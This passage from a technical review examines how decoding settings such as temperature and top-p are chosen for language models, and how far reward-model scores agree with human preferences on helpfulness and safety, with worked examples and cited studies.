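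Wang and colleagues also compared AutoDeco with a tougher baseline, the best fixed setting. They found this setting by searching on the test problems themselves, first over temperature in steps of 0.1 and then over top-p. AutoDeco came within one point of it throughout. They concluded that AutoDeco is better than any tuning a developer could do in practice, since nobody can tune on the real test. But they didn't try a setting tuned on separate problems, which might have done nearly as well. The result also suggests that one well-chosen setting per task gives most of the improvement in correctness that tuning can provide, though the best setting changes with the task. For Llama-Nemotron-8B, it was temperature 0.8 on one mathematics competition and 0.3 on a set of graduate-level science questions, with top-p 0.6 for both.

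### Training the decoder on right and wrong

AutoDeco learns by imitating correct solutions. In *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding*, Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained more directly on correctness. They also kept the language model frozen, and used trial and error to train a small network, which they call an adapter. The adapter chooses how to decode, the model answers, and a checker marks the answer right or wrong. Training then makes the choices that led to right answers more likely.

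Their first adapter chooses one setting for each prompt from a short list, based on the prompt and the number of attempts allowed. The researchers tested a large pool of settings on validation problems, then built the list one setting at a time. At each step, they added the setting that most improved the results of using the best listed setting for each problem. If setting A solves problems 1 to 6, B solves 1 to 5 and C solves only 7 and 8, they would add A and then C, although B solves more problems than C on its own.

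With Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, this adapter got 72.9% of MATH problems right on the first attempt, while the best fixed strategy got 71.7%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so the difference could be chance. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, accuracy rose from 11.4% to 14.5%, with margins of error of more than 2 points.

The second adapter, which chooses among four temperatures at every token, did much better. It raised first-attempt accuracy on MATH from 71.3% under greedy decoding to 78.0%, and to 80.8% when it was also given the number of tokens remaining before the length limit. These results are surprisingly high, since the best fixed strategy in the first experiment solved only 76.7% of the problems with eight attempts at each. Su and colleagues looked for a simple rule behind the adapter's choices but found none. An adapter given only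 the model's uncertainty at each token reached about 72%, so the gain must come from something else in the model's internal state. AutoDeco also sets the temperature for each token, but it only roughly matched the best fixed setting. It would be unwise to expect the larger gain elsewhere until another group repeats it.

Both projects needed tasks with checkable answers. In *Test-Time Adaptive Decoding Policy via Learning for Self-Improving Generation*, Bhardwaj, Ong and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach on summaries, which have no single correct answer. Their network adjusts temperature between 0.2 and 1.2 and top-p between 0.8 and 1.0 as the summary grows. They scored the summaries with a formula. Half its weight goes to ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears, in the same order, in the generated one. The rest covers length, important words from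 the source, repetition, and whether the summary ends with a punctuation mark.

They then varied the formula and trained a new policy for each version. The table gives some results for Granite-3.3-2B, a small IBM model, on summarizing scientific papers. Scores are comparable only within a row, because each row uses a different formula.

| Formula | Learned policy | Greedy | Temperature 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
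| ROUGE-L only | 0.169 | 0.158 | 0.170 |
| ROUGE-L, length and repetition | 0.448 | 0.335 | 0.400 |
| Full formula without source words | 0.349 | 0.219 | 0.275 |
| Full formula | 0.353 | 0.220 | 0.275 |

The learned policy beat a fixed temperature of 0.3 by 28% when the reward was the full formula, but did no better when the reward was ROUGE-L alone. Bhardwaj and colleagues concluded that overlap with a reference isn't enough and that a good reward needs the other terms. It could equally be that changing the temperature easily improves the scores for length, repetition and punctuation, whether or not the summaries get better. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the researchers judged every policy by the formula it had trained on. They also compared the learned policy with only one fixed temperature above zero, so a fixed temperature of 0.7 might have done as well.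 A hand-written formula therefore has the same weakness as a reward model, since its score can rise without the text improving, and it measures quality more crudely.

### A temperature without labels

Another approach uses no answers or ratings at all. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, noticed that a model's uncertainty rises slowly with temperature and then shoots up, and that the best temperature tends to lie near the bend. Their method, called TURN, measures uncertainty by entropy:

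$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. In the three-token example, it is 0.44 at temperature 0.5, 0.83 at temperature 1, and 1.02 at temperature 2.

TURN works as follows.

1. Pick prompts at random from the task and generate a response to each at a series of temperatures 0.1 apart.
2. Calculate the entropy at every token, using the 1,000 most probable candidates, and average it for each temperature.
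3. Take the logarithm of each average.
4. Find the lowest temperature at which the curve of logarithms starts to bend upwards.
5. Use that temperature if the final answer will be the most common one among many responses (majority voting). Add 0.1 for best-of-N.

The logarithm of entropy curves upwards when entropy's percentage growth speeds up. Suppose the average entropy is 0.20, 0.24, 0.28, 0.36 and 0.60 at temperatures 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. It grows by 20%, 17%, 29% and 67% between successive temperatures. The percentage growth starts to speed up after 0.7, so TURN picks 0.7.

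Raising the temperature automatically raises entropy somewhat. To see whether this effect explained the jump, Du and colleagues made the model reproduce its greedy response while they measured entropy at higher temperatures. Entropy stayed low, so the jump must come from errors in the generated text, with each bad token making another more likely. They illustrated this with a simulation in which an error probability *p* becomes $1-(1-p)^2$ after each bad token. Starting from 10%, three bad tokens in a row raise it to 19%, 34% and then 57%.

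The researchers compared TURN with a full search over temperatures. They tested 13 models on 200 MATH problems with majority voting, and 13 on 100 short programming problems, where a problem counted as solved if any response passed the tests. The temperature TURN chose came within 2 points of the best accuracy for 12 of the 13 models on mathematics and 11 of the 13 on code. Compared with the best temperature, it lost an average of 0.32% in accuracy on mathematics and 0.59% on code. For one model that they examined in detail, 40 responses per temperature were enough to keep the loss to 0.2%.

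These are good results for a method that uses no reference answers, although a sensible fixed temperature also came close. A temperature of 0.7 for every model lost 0.8% on mathematics, and 0.9 lost 0.9% on code. Su and colleagues also ran TURN with one attempt per MATH problem, and it reached 72.7%, almost the same as their trained adapter for whole prompts.

The main limit of entropy is that it measures how unsure the model is, not whether the text is what the user wanted. A dull answer and a confident falsehood can both have low entropy. The bend in the entropy curve marks the temperature at which text starts to become incoherent. That is a reasonable upper limit when many varied attempts will be pooled, but someone who needs a single reliable answer may want a lower temperature. Du and colleagues tested only mathematics and code, so there's little reason yet to rely on the bend for stories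 or advice.

### Matching a reference

Sometimes the goal is to make one model behave like another. Quantization compresses a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits, typically 3 or 4 in place of 16. It saves memory but distorts the token probabilities. TempQuant looks for the temperature and top-p that best undo the distortion. It collects a few hundred unlabelled responses, records the token probabilities of both models on the same text, and searches a grid of settings for the pair that brings the compressed model closest to the original. To measure closeness it normally uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

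$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

where *p* holds the original model's probabilities and *q* the compressed model's. The result is zero when the two match. Suppose the original gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and compression swaps the first two. The divergence is 0.63. Sampling the compressed model at temperature 2 changes its probabilities to 0.28, 0.52 and 0.20, and the divergence falls to 0.38. The order is still wrong, which temperature can't fix, but the original's favourite token has some of its probability back.

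Athmaram and colleagues tested a 3-bit version of Qwen3-4B on MATH. At the usual temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.95, the compressed model got 23.7% right. Qwen's recommended settings for compressed models, which add a presence penalty, raised this to 33.8%. TempQuant chose a temperature of 1.01 with top-p switched off and reached 51.0%, close to the best result from tuning on graded answers. The original model gets about 95%, so the compressed model was still much less accurate.

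Most of TempQuant's gain came from ending the repetition, and raising the temperature to 1.0 alone would have achieved nearly as much. Averaged over four benchmarks, the compressed model scored 23.1% at temperature 0.6, 38.3% at temperature 1.0, and 40.0% with TempQuant's setting for a requested temperature of 0.6. The method made almost no difference on another compressed model, which rarely repeated itself.

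Which setting is "closest to the original" also depends on how one measures the distance. KL divergence as written above is large when the compressed model gives a low probability to a token that is likely under the original. Swapping *p* and *q* gives a measure that is large when the compressed model gives a high probability to a token that is unlikely under the original. For a requested temperature of 0.6, using the first version gave 1.13 and using the second gave 0.15. A variant of TempQuant that adjusts the setting at every token averaged 39.1% on the benchmarks with the first version and 11.1% with the second. On short summaries, where the compressed model didn't loop, the second version kept the variety of the text closer to the original's. A developer has to know which kind of failure matters before choosing the measure, and still needs a way to choose the original model's setting.

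MAUVE, an older measure by Pillutla and colleagues, compares generated text with human writing. It uses a language model to convert each text in a generated collection and a human one into a list of numbers, groups similar texts into clusters, and compares how the two collections are spread across the clusters. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means a closer match. MAUVE can detect a setting whose stories all resemble each other, a problem that scoring one response at a time can miss. But it rates whole collections, so it doesn't show whether a particular response answered its prompt, and it needs a large sample of the right kind of human text. Typical human writing also may not be what users want from an assistant.

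### The maker's default

The easiest alternative is to use the decoding parameters recommended by the model's developer, who has probably tested the model more than anyone else. There is also a technical reason to stay close to the default. Su and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning usually runs with fixed decoding parameters, so changing them later means using the model under conditions it wasn't trained for.

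Many closed models no longer let developers choose decoding parameters. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, any request with a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k will return an error, and developers should remove those parameters. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists much the same restrictions as the page for Claude Fable 5, and rules out specifying both temperature and top-p in the same request. The change surprised some users. In a forum thread from the spring, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer asked how to get near-repeatable output without being able to set temperature to 0.

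OpenAI's developer reference page, *Create chat completion*, warns that support for parameters differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on the company's forum, a user who tried a temperature of 0.1 with GPT-5 nano got an error message saying that only the default of 1 was allowed. The same thread lists temperature and top-p as working with the chat version of GPT-5. According to a user in a later thread, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, more of the reasoning models now accept both parameters when the developer turns reasoning off.

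Developers of open-weight models can only recommend decoding settings, since anyone running the model controls the decoder. Wang and colleagues note that DeepSeek recommends different temperatures for different kinds of task. Qwen recommends temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95 for Qwen3, and the same values for its 4-bit versions, with a presence penalty of 1.5 to stop endless repetition. Other people who release 3-bit versions copy the same temperature and top-p. The TempQuant results show how badly settings can work when they are reused for a compressed model. Developers choose defaults for the model they tested, and those defaults may not work well after compression or further training.

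### The reply from the other side

Supporters of reward models can accept nearly all of this. If a task has an answer key, the developer should use it. But most requests to a chat assistant, such as for a condolence letter or a holiday plan, have no single correct answer. AutoDeco, TURN and the decoding adapters have shown gains only on tasks that a program can grade. Human readers can judge open-ended responses, but too slowly to compare many settings.

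Accuracy against an answer key also often differs little between decoding settings, as Renze and Guven found with multiple-choice exams. The uncompressed Qwen3-4B averaged 74.1% on its four benchmarks at temperature 0.3, 75.4% at 0.6 and 75.5% at 1.0. The choice between 0.6 and 1.0 then depends on tone, clarity and variety, which the benchmarks don't measure.

Without an answer key, people tend to write a formula that rewards countable things such as length and punctuation, as happened in the summarisation experiment. A reward model at least learns from people's choices between whole responses. A sensible compromise for a general assistant is to grade the mathematics and code prompts by their answers and use reward scores for the rest, as Dhuliawala and colleagues did when they trained their decoder. But good results on the graded prompts can't show that the reward model ranks settings for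 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a condolence letter, the way readers would.

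## Do reward scores rank settings as human readers would?

For open-ended prompts, the only direct way to check a reward model's ranking of settings is to ask readers which setting's responses they prefer. Researchers more often measure the model's accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the response people chose from a pair. Accuracy doesn't show whether the model's average scores put settings in the right order. Some reward models with low accuracy rank settings better than others with higher accuracy.

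### How accuracy and ranking come apart

Suppose readers prefer setting B's response to setting A's on 60% of prompts. A reward model agrees with the readers on 65% of pairs, and its mistakes are random, so they are equally likely whichever setting did better. It will pick B on 65% of the prompts where B is better and on 35% of the prompts where A is better, which gives B a measured win rate of

$$0.60 \times 0.65 + 0.40 \times 0.35 = 0.53$$

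In general, if *w* is B's true win rate and *a* is the reward model's accuracy, the measured win rate *w′* satisfies

$$w' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (2a - 1)\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

An accuracy of 65% shrinks B's lead from 10 points to 3 but doesn't reverse it. The lead is about two standard errors with 1,000 prompts and nearly four with 4,000. So if its errors are random, a mediocre reward model can still rank settings correctly, but it needs more prompts than an accurate one.

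Now suppose the reward model agrees with readers on 80% of the prompts where A is better but on only 55% of those where B is better. Its overall accuracy is still 65%. B's measured win rate becomes

$$0.60 \times 0.55 + 0.40 \times 0.20 = 0.41$$

Setting A now wins, even though it is the wrong choice, and testing more prompts only makes the developer more confident in it. Average scores have the same problem, because averaging cancels out the reward model's random errors but not its systematic ones.

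Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, drew a similar distinction for automatic metrics used to compare text generators, treating human judgments as unbiased but noisy and metrics as biased but consistent. In machine translation, metrics identified the better of two systems more reliably than human judgments did when there were few judgments or the systems were close in quality. This result favours automatic scoring for decoding settings, which are often close in quality, since most developers can afford only a few human judgments. The advantage fades as human judgments accumulate, because averaging reduces their noise but doesn't remove a metric's bias.

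### What checks against people have found

The WebGPT project provides some of the best early evidence for reward scores. Nakano and colleagues trained a second 175-billion-parameter "validation" reward model on a separate part of their human comparisons. They used one reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers, then used the validation model to predict how often people would prefer the picked answers to ordinary ones. The predictions were close to people's actual choices. With 64 candidates, people preferred the picked answer 68% of the time.

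On the reward scale, a preference of 68% corresponds to a gap of about 0.75 points. Decoding settings often differ by much less. Nakano and colleagues later used the validation model to measure smaller gaps, such as the 0.13-point gain from doubling the number of human demonstrations in training. That gap corresponds to a preference of only 53%, which would take about a thousand human comparisons to confirm. Checking the model on large gaps therefore doesn't guarantee that it measures small ones correctly.

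The validation model stopped being a good predictor when the answers came from a language model trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Such training can teach a language model to produce whatever the reward model overrates. Choosing one of ten decoding settings optimizes the answers far less. But most chat assistants have already had this kind of training before anyone tunes their temperature, so the validation model may be a poor predictor for them too.

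Reward models have improved since then. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 of them on 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model had to score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best model averaged 84.1% across six kinds of task. It scored 98.4% at telling relevant answers from off-topic ones and 84.6% on factual accuracy, but only 66.3% on precise instructions such as answering without the letter "u".

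Malik and colleagues then tested whether the benchmark predicted results in use. They generated 16 responses per prompt with one language model, had each of 113 reward models choose the best, and graded the choices on seven other benchmarks. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. The benchmark was much less informative when they used 17 reward models for reinforcement learning. It identified the poor reward models, but those scoring about 50 to 68 produced similar results, and some high-scoring ones did badly because they came from a different model family than the language model being trained. The 0.87 correlation is encouraging for choosing among responses from one language model, although most of the seven benchmarks have answer keys, unlike the prompts for which a developer needs a reward model.

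In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) present Preference Proxy Evaluations, a test that includes 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two unnamed language models. They calculated each reward model's accuracy, meaning how often it agreed with a voter, and how closely its ranking of 20 language models matched the voters'.

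| Scorer | Agreement with voters (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 0.93 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 0.88 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 0.76 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 62.0 | 0.65 |
| ArmoRM | 60.6 | 0.89 |
| Length alone | 59.8 | 0.34 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 0.95 |

The last two rows show both kinds of error. Skywork's Gemma model agreed with individual voters only slightly more often than chance, yet it ranked the 20 language models almost perfectly, so its mistakes must have been spread fairly evenly over them. Scoring by length alone matched more votes but ranked the models badly, because it always favoured the wordy ones. ArmoRM, which Dhuliawala and colleagues used to train their AdaptiveDecoder, had modest accuracy and ranked the models well.

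An agreement rate of 67% also looks better given that Nakano and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time. Suppose each labeler independently sides with the majority view with probability *q*. Two labelers then agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which equals 0.73 when *q* is about 0.84. Even a reward model that always predicted the majority view would therefore match a single labeler only 84% of the time. A model that matched 67% of labels would be right about the majority view roughly three times in four. Chatbot Arena's voters work without the labelers' long instructions, so they probably agree less often, which would put the maximum match rate below 84%.

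The high rank correlations don't carry over directly to decoding settings, because the 20 language models came from many developers and differed widely in ability, while two settings of one model may differ only slightly. Frick and colleagues also used nine of the reward models to choose training examples for Llama 3.1 8B, and collected 12,190 votes on the resulting language models. Agreement with individual voters was the best predictor of which reward models gave good results, while rank correlation predicted almost nothing. Skywork's Gemma model had a rank correlation of 0.95, but people rated the language model it produced at 1173, no better than Llama without this training at 1178, and rated Athene-RM-70B's at 1216.

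Frick and colleagues suggested that training requires finer judgments than ranking whole models does. Choosing a setting falls somewhere between the two, since the responses all come from one model but the scores are averaged over many prompts. In another part of their test, the reward models had to tell right from wrong answers by the same language model to the same question. Athene-RM-70B chose the right one 69% of the time and ArmoRM 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, no reward model did better than 59%.

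### The missing study of decoding settings

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have ranked temperatures or top-p values by both reward score and human preference. The nearest evidence comes from LLM judges, which are general-purpose language models prompted to rate responses. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared the ratings of two such judges with human ratings of responses that GPT-2 wrote at low, medium and high temperatures.

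| Temperature | Llama 3 8B: correlation | Llama 3 8B: average error | Qwen 2.5 7B: correlation | Qwen 2.5 7B: average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.17 | 32.0 | 0.31 | 22.1 |
| Medium | 0.37 | 26.8 | 0.44 | 19.1 |
| High | 0.26 | 24.3 | 0.18 | 14.7 |

The average error is how far the judge's rating was from the human one, in either direction. For both judges it was largest at low temperature, so the errors varied with the setting. If most of them were in the same direction, they would distort a ranking, but the figures don't show their direction. The paper's statistics also imply only about 300 responses in all, or roughly 100 per temperature, so chance could explain the differences in correlation. GPT-2 is also a very weak model by current standards.

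Creative writing, where temperature probably matters most to readers, may be harder to rank. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which compares language models on marketing ideas, found that LLM judges' rankings typically correlated with human panels' rankings at 0.35 or less, and that changing the judge often changed the order. The LLM judges that Frick and colleagues tested on everyday requests from Chatbot Arena reached correlations of 0.85 to 0.97. A judge that ranks well on general chat therefore may not rank stories or slogans well, and the same may be true of reward models.

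Filling the gap would not take a large project. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025), which proposes a new decoding method, supplements its reward-model results with 502 pairwise judgments from 40 people. Those judgments compared methods, but the same number would be enough to check a reward model's ranking of two or three temperatures, at least where the differences were large.

Until someone does this, the evidence supports only a limited answer. On ordinary requests, a good reward model will probably score a setting lower if it is much worse than another. When two settings are close in quality, their order may depend on scoring errors that one of them triggers more often.

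### Length

Length bias is the best known of these errors. Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 points per 100 tokens whatever the quality. Setting A's responses are on average 80 tokens longer than setting B's, and 0.05 points worse. The extra length adds 0.08, so the measured gap is

$$-0.05 + 0.08 = 0.03$$

and the worse setting wins.

Decoding parameters can easily cause differences in response length. A response ends when the decoder picks a special end token or reaches the length limit, so any parameter that changes the end token's probability also changes the average length. A setting that makes the model repeat itself can produce very long responses.

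Some preference for length is legitimate, because longer answers often contain more information. Scoring by length alone matched 60% of the Chatbot Arena votes. But reward models favour length and jargon more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used pairs of responses rewritten to differ in one feature. Reward models favoured the longer version 60% of the time and people 34%. For the version with more jargon, the figures were 48% and 21%. The two results on length are compatible, because extra length in ordinary responses usually comes with extra information, while in the rewritten pairs much of it was probably padding, which readers tend to dislike.

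Frick and colleagues found that reward models differ widely in how often they agree with people who preferred the shorter response. On those votes, agreement fell from 67% to 56% for Athene-RM-70B and from 62% to 40% for Eurus-RM-7B, but rose from 59% to 63% for Nemotron-4-340B. Some fall is to be expected even without length bias, because if people usually prefer longer responses, the votes for shorter ones include a larger share of careless or unusual votes. That can hardly explain Eurus-RM-7B's 40%, which is below the 50% expected from chance.

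This matters more to a developer than a small difference in overall accuracy. Eurus-RM-7B and InternLM2-7B-Reward have almost the same accuracy, but Eurus would be the riskier choice for comparing settings whose responses differ in length.

### Formatting and common words

Reward models also respond to layout. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) examines several such biases and measures them by counting features such as paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks used for bold text.

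A frequency penalty could interact with this bias because formatting marks appear often. With a penalty of 0.5, a bold marker that has already appeared ten times has its logit lowered by 5, which makes it about 150 times less likely relative to a token that hasn't appeared. The response will probably contain less bold text, and a reward model biased toward bold text will score it lower, even if readers don't care. This is a prediction from how the penalty works, and it needs testing on real responses.

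Reward models can also favor common words. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary, up to about 256,000 tokens, as a complete answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In most of the models, words that occur more often in English scored higher, although frequency shouldn't matter much to how good an answer is.

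Positive words are also more common in English, so the researchers repeated the analysis while controlling for how positive or negative each word was. The table shows how many of the ten reward models significantly favoured frequent words.

| Question | Before the control | After the control |
|---|---|---|
| The best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| The greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| The worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

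Christian and colleagues suggested that reward models get their preference for common words from the language models they are built on, which learned to predict those words.

A bias towards common words might give low-temperature responses a small bonus unrelated to their quality, because likely tokens tend to be common words. This inference is weak because the experiment used one-word answers, the effect mostly disappeared for "best" after the control, and a word can be rare in English but very likely in a particular sentence. Nobody appears to have measured the effect on whole responses. If it exists, it would oppose any bias towards the longer or more elaborate responses that a higher temperature might produce, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel.

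Reward scores can also misrank settings when many answers are equally good. RewardBench 2 includes questions like "Name a color of the rainbow", for which a reward model should score "red" and "green" about the same. If it scores "green" higher, a high temperature that produces a mixture of colours gets the average of their scores, while greedy decoding gets the score of the one colour it always names. Over hundreds of different questions these differences should mostly average out, but they won't if the reward model systematically gives the most obvious answer a higher score.

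### Responses that fall apart

High temperatures sometimes make a response turn into nonsense, and a reward model that penalizes this too little will overrate high temperatures. Open-Assistant (2023) published an example in a file of sample responses with their reward scores. The prompt was a question about how to protect one's eyes when looking at a screen for more than ten hours a day.

| Response | Reward score |
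|---|---|
| Advises breaks, sleep and exercise, then says the same thing again | −1.17 |
| Begins with good advice about looking away every 20 minutes, then turns into random word fragments and symbols | −1.43 |
| Says in two sentences that long periods are bad and that one should take regular breaks and exercise | −2.08 |

The collapsed response scored 0.65 points higher than the short sensible one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means people should prefer the collapsed response about 66% of the time, which is hard to believe. Its higher score may be due to its detailed opening or its length.

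Other scores in the file show similar problems. For a question about choosing a retirement plan, the highest score, 0.26, went to a response that stopped mid-sentence, while two complete answers got −0.36 and −0.46. For a question about what to look for in a new television, a bare numbered list scored −0.37 and a paragraph of advice scored −0.95. A developer who used these scores to set the length limit might not notice that the limit was cutting answers off.

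The examples are few, and they come from an early reward model. The best models on RewardBench 2 rarely prefer an off-topic answer to a relevant one, so they may well give collapsed responses low scores too. But a reward model that penalizes collapses too lightly can still misrank settings. Suppose 5% of responses at a high temperature collapse, and readers would rate a collapsed response 3 points lower than a normal one, but the reward model scores it only 0.5 lower. The collapses then lower the setting's average by 0.025 points instead of 0.15, and the difference of 0.125 is more than enough to change which of two close settings ranks higher.

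### Correcting the scores

The usual remedy for length bias is to estimate how much the score rises with length and subtract that amount. In the earlier example, subtracting 0.1 points per 100 tokens lowers setting A's score by 0.08 and correctly puts it 0.05 behind B. But the right amount to subtract is hard to find. Suppose scores rise by 0.15 per 100 tokens, of which 0.10 is bias and 0.05 reflects useful extra content. A setting whose responses are 80 tokens longer then has a raw lead of 0.12, of which 0.04 is deserved. Subtracting the whole trend removes the deserved part too, so the two settings tie.

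*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports earlier findings that length corrections often go too far and make results worse. To avoid treating all length as bad, its own test uses mathematics questions, whose correct answers a model can shorten or pad without making them wrong, and checks whether padding changes which answer the reward model prefers. Before using any reward model, a developer could similarly estimate its length bias alone by padding some good responses without adding information and measuring how much their scores rise.

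Retraining the reward model is another option. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, further training on rewritten pairs reduced the preference for longer versions from 60% to 45%, still above the 34% for humans. The preference for jargon fell from 48% to about 23%, close to the human 21%. Accuracy on the original RewardBench dropped by only about 0.9%, so the retraining is worthwhile even though it only partly corrects the preference for length.

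Correcting for length may also let other biases determine the ranking. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when a reward model relies on several related features, removing one redirects optimization towards the rest. The effect should be weaker when choosing among a few settings than when training a model, because the settings can't adapt to the scorer. Length may not be the largest problem, either. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, controlling for length only modestly changed the agreement between the LLM judges and people.

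### Using several reward models

A developer can also score the responses with several reward models and trust a ranking only if the models agree on it. This helps only if the models make different errors, which is doubtful for two from the same project, such as Open-Assistant's pair.

Christian and colleagues' results suggest that reward models from different developers also share faults. They had the ten models rank more than 7,000 things and ideas, and compared the results with rankings from a website where people vote on which of two items ranks higher. The average correlation was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking. (These are Kendall correlations, which usually come out lower than the Spearman correlations given earlier.) People ranked "Universe" first, while the reward models ranked it about 320th on average. Shared faults don't explain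 the whole gap, because the website's users are not a representative sample and saw pictures that the reward models did not. All ten reward models were also built on either Gemma 2 or a version of Llama 3, so they are less independent than their different developers would suggest.

Combining scorers doesn't seem to add much accuracy either. In Frick and colleagues' test, a group of LLM judges agreed with 68.6% of votes, compared with 67.7% for the best single judge given the same instructions. Several reward models are most useful when their rankings differ. If one ranks temperature 0.7 first and another ranks 1.0 first, the developer knows that the scores can't determine which setting is better and that people need to read the responses.

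### Reading the responses

Reading responses is the best protection against gross failures. If 5% of a setting's responses collapse, someone who reads 50 of them has a 92% chance of seeing at least one collapse, though the chance falls to 39% if only 1% collapse. Reading 50 responses takes an hour or two and also reveals cut-off answers, odd formatting and padding. A sensible next step is to read the pairs with the largest score gaps, where a serious fault in the reward model is most likely to show.

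Human readers can also test whether the reward model favors one of two settings. For each of 100 prompts, people choose the better of two responses without knowing which setting produced which. The evaluator then counts how often the reward model agrees with them, separately for the prompts where they preferred A and those where they preferred B. In the example at the start, the model would agree on about 32 of the 40 prompts where A was better but only 33 of the 60 where B was better. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, and it would show that A's lead in reward score came from the reward model's bias. A hundred comparisons are too few to rank two settings of similar quality, but they are enough to detect a strong bias before it determines the ranking.

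## Do reward scores show which setting is safer?

Average reward scores are poorly suited to finding harmful responses, such as usable instructions for a weapon. A single one can matter more than hundreds of slightly dull answers. Someone who reads 50 responses will probably notice a fault that affects one in twenty, but harmful responses should be much rarer than that in ordinary use.

### Rare harms in an average

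Suppose a reward model scores harmful responses 6 points below the rest. This is a severe penalty, since under the Bradley-Terry formula a 6-point gap means people should prefer the other response more than 99% of the time. If 0.1% of responses are harmful under setting A and 0.5% under setting B, the difference lowers B's average by only

$$(0.005 - 0.001) \times 6 = 0.024$$

If the reward model adds 0.1 points per 100 tokens of length, B could make up the difference in score if its responses were 24 tokens longer. Yet a service that answers a million prompts a day would produce 5,000 harmful responses under B and 1,000 under A. Win rates are no more sensitive, because the extra harmful responses affect at most 0.4% of comparisons.

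For finding the safer setting, counting harmful responses works much better than averaging reward scores. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, a gap of 0.024 points between two settings' averages reaches two standard errors only with about 56,000 responses per setting. A difference between harmful response rates of 0.1% and 0.5% reaches two standard errors with about 1,500 per setting, because counting leaves out the variation in tone, length and detail among harmless responses.

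Even finding no harmful responses in a sample of 1,000 can't rule out a true rate of about 0.3%, three times setting A's. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding none is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which is still 5% when *p* is 0.3%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 responses, none of them harmful. These figures assume independent responses, so ten responses to each of 100 prompts provide less information than one response to each of 1,000.

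### One score for two aims

Safety also depends on the prompt in a way that clarity or politeness doesn't. Refusing is right when someone asks how to make a bomb and wrong when someone asks how to kill an enemy in a video game. A score that combines both kinds of prompt depends heavily on the number of each.

The invented example below uses a perfect scorer, which gives 1 point for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and 0 otherwise.

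| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 98% | 90% |
| Harmless prompts answered | 80% | 95% |
| Average score if 90% of prompts are harmful | 0.962 | 0.905 |
| Average score if 10% of prompts are harmful | 0.818 | 0.945 |

Setting A scores higher on the mostly harmful prompts and B scores higher on the mostly harmless ones. Yet A refuses a fifth of harmless requests, and B fails to refuse harmful requests five times as often as A does. B scores higher whenever fewer than about 65% of the prompts are harmful, which would be true of almost any realistic sample of requests. The reward model scored every response correctly here, so a more accurate one wouldn't solve the problem.

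Developers recognised by 2022 that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. That year, Anthropic released separate sets of preference data for each. For the helpful set, people asked a model for assistance and chose the more helpful of two responses. For the harmless set, they tried to provoke harmful responses, and the less harmful of the two is labelled as preferred. Meta used this data for Llama 2-Chat, released in 2023, and counted 122,387 helpful comparisons and 43,966 harmless ones. Responses in the harmless set were about half as long as those in the helpful set.

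Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2-Chat, one for helpfulness and one for safety. On Meta's helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model agreed with people 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On the safety comparisons, the safety model was only slightly ahead, at 64.5% to the helpfulness model's 62.8%. Both responses were unsafe in 35% of the safety comparisons, so a higher safety score could mean only that one response was less unsafe than the other.

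To combine the scores during training, Meta used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as potentially risky or the safety score was below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. This kept helpful but dangerous responses from scoring high, as long as the safety model recognised the danger. On Meta's test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe responses fell below it.

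Many newer reward models go back to a single score. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on human ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with no separate rating for safety. A version trained on helpfulness alone did slightly better than one trained on all five, including on safety tests (94.6% against 94.0%). Wang and colleagues also liked that a single score avoids having to weight attributes that may conflict. The result suggests that a reward model can learn to prefer refusals of dangerous requests without safety ratings, perhaps because raters seldom rate dangerous answers as helpful, or because the underlying language model had already had safety training.

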